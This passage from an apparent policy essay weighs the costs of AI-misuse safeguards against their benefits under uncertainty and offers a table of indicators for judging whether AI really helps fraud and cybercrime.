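A programme like this would take years, and models change within months. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait. The precautionary principle favours acting before a harm becomes widespread. The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be severe and irreversible, as with an epidemic, because a study's results can't undo it. A safeguard with a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion in harm is worth up to $100 million, even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

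But nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. If it is 0.01%, the same safeguard is worth only $1 million. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can also justify almost any cost. Safeguards burden legitimate users, including security staff who use the same models to find weaknesses before criminals do. Strict rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and determined offenders can switch to open-weight models. Money spent on a speculative AI threat also can't be spent on preventing ordinary fraud.

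Hughes and colleagues tell policymakers "don't panic", because AI had not transformed the cybercrime they studied. They also want AI companies to maintain their safeguards. These positions are compatible, since a modest safeguard can be worth having without proof of large uplift. It should have an end date, and governments should renew it only after reviewing new evidence. A permanent restriction on a widely useful model needs a much stronger case.

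Many measures against fraud are useful regardless of how much AI helps criminals. A bank that delays a suspicious payment protects the customer whether a person or a chatbot wrote the scam message. Governments can therefore do a good deal about ordinary fraud while researchers are still working out AI's share. Proof of uplift matters most for measures aimed at AI itself, and the following signs would help to decide whether to tighten or relax them.

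| Indicator | If uplift is real | If uplift is illusory | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and unexposed crimes | The exposed crime grows faster as offenders adopt AI | Both grow at the same rate | Changes in reporting, or AI use in both crimes |
| Fraud by language | Fastest growth in languages that few offenders speak | Similar growth in all languages | Groups recruiting new native speakers |
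| Services that AI can replace | Prices fall while the volume of crime holds or rises | Prices and volumes follow their old trends | Police raids and fake advertisements |
| Staff in scam groups | Takings per worker rise | Takings per worker do not change | Forced labour that costs less than AI |
| Fees for laundering | Fees rise as more victims pay | Fees do not change | Stricter banks, which also push fees up |
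| Loss of access to AI | Takings fall and stay down until access returns | Takings hardly change | Switching to another model |
| Trial results by stage | Gains reach the last stage, including payment | Gains stop at clicks, drafts or plans | Tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails |
| Repeated trials | Gains persist or grow with new models | Early gains vanish in larger trials | Leaked tasks, or control groups that use AI |

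No single row would be conclusive, and some real gains would leave most of the indicators unchanged. If AI helped a lone expert carry out one catastrophic attack, prices, staffing and average trial results would stay the same. For that kind of crime, researchers have to rely more on tests of what the models can do and forecasts of who might use them, because any indicator would change only after the attack.
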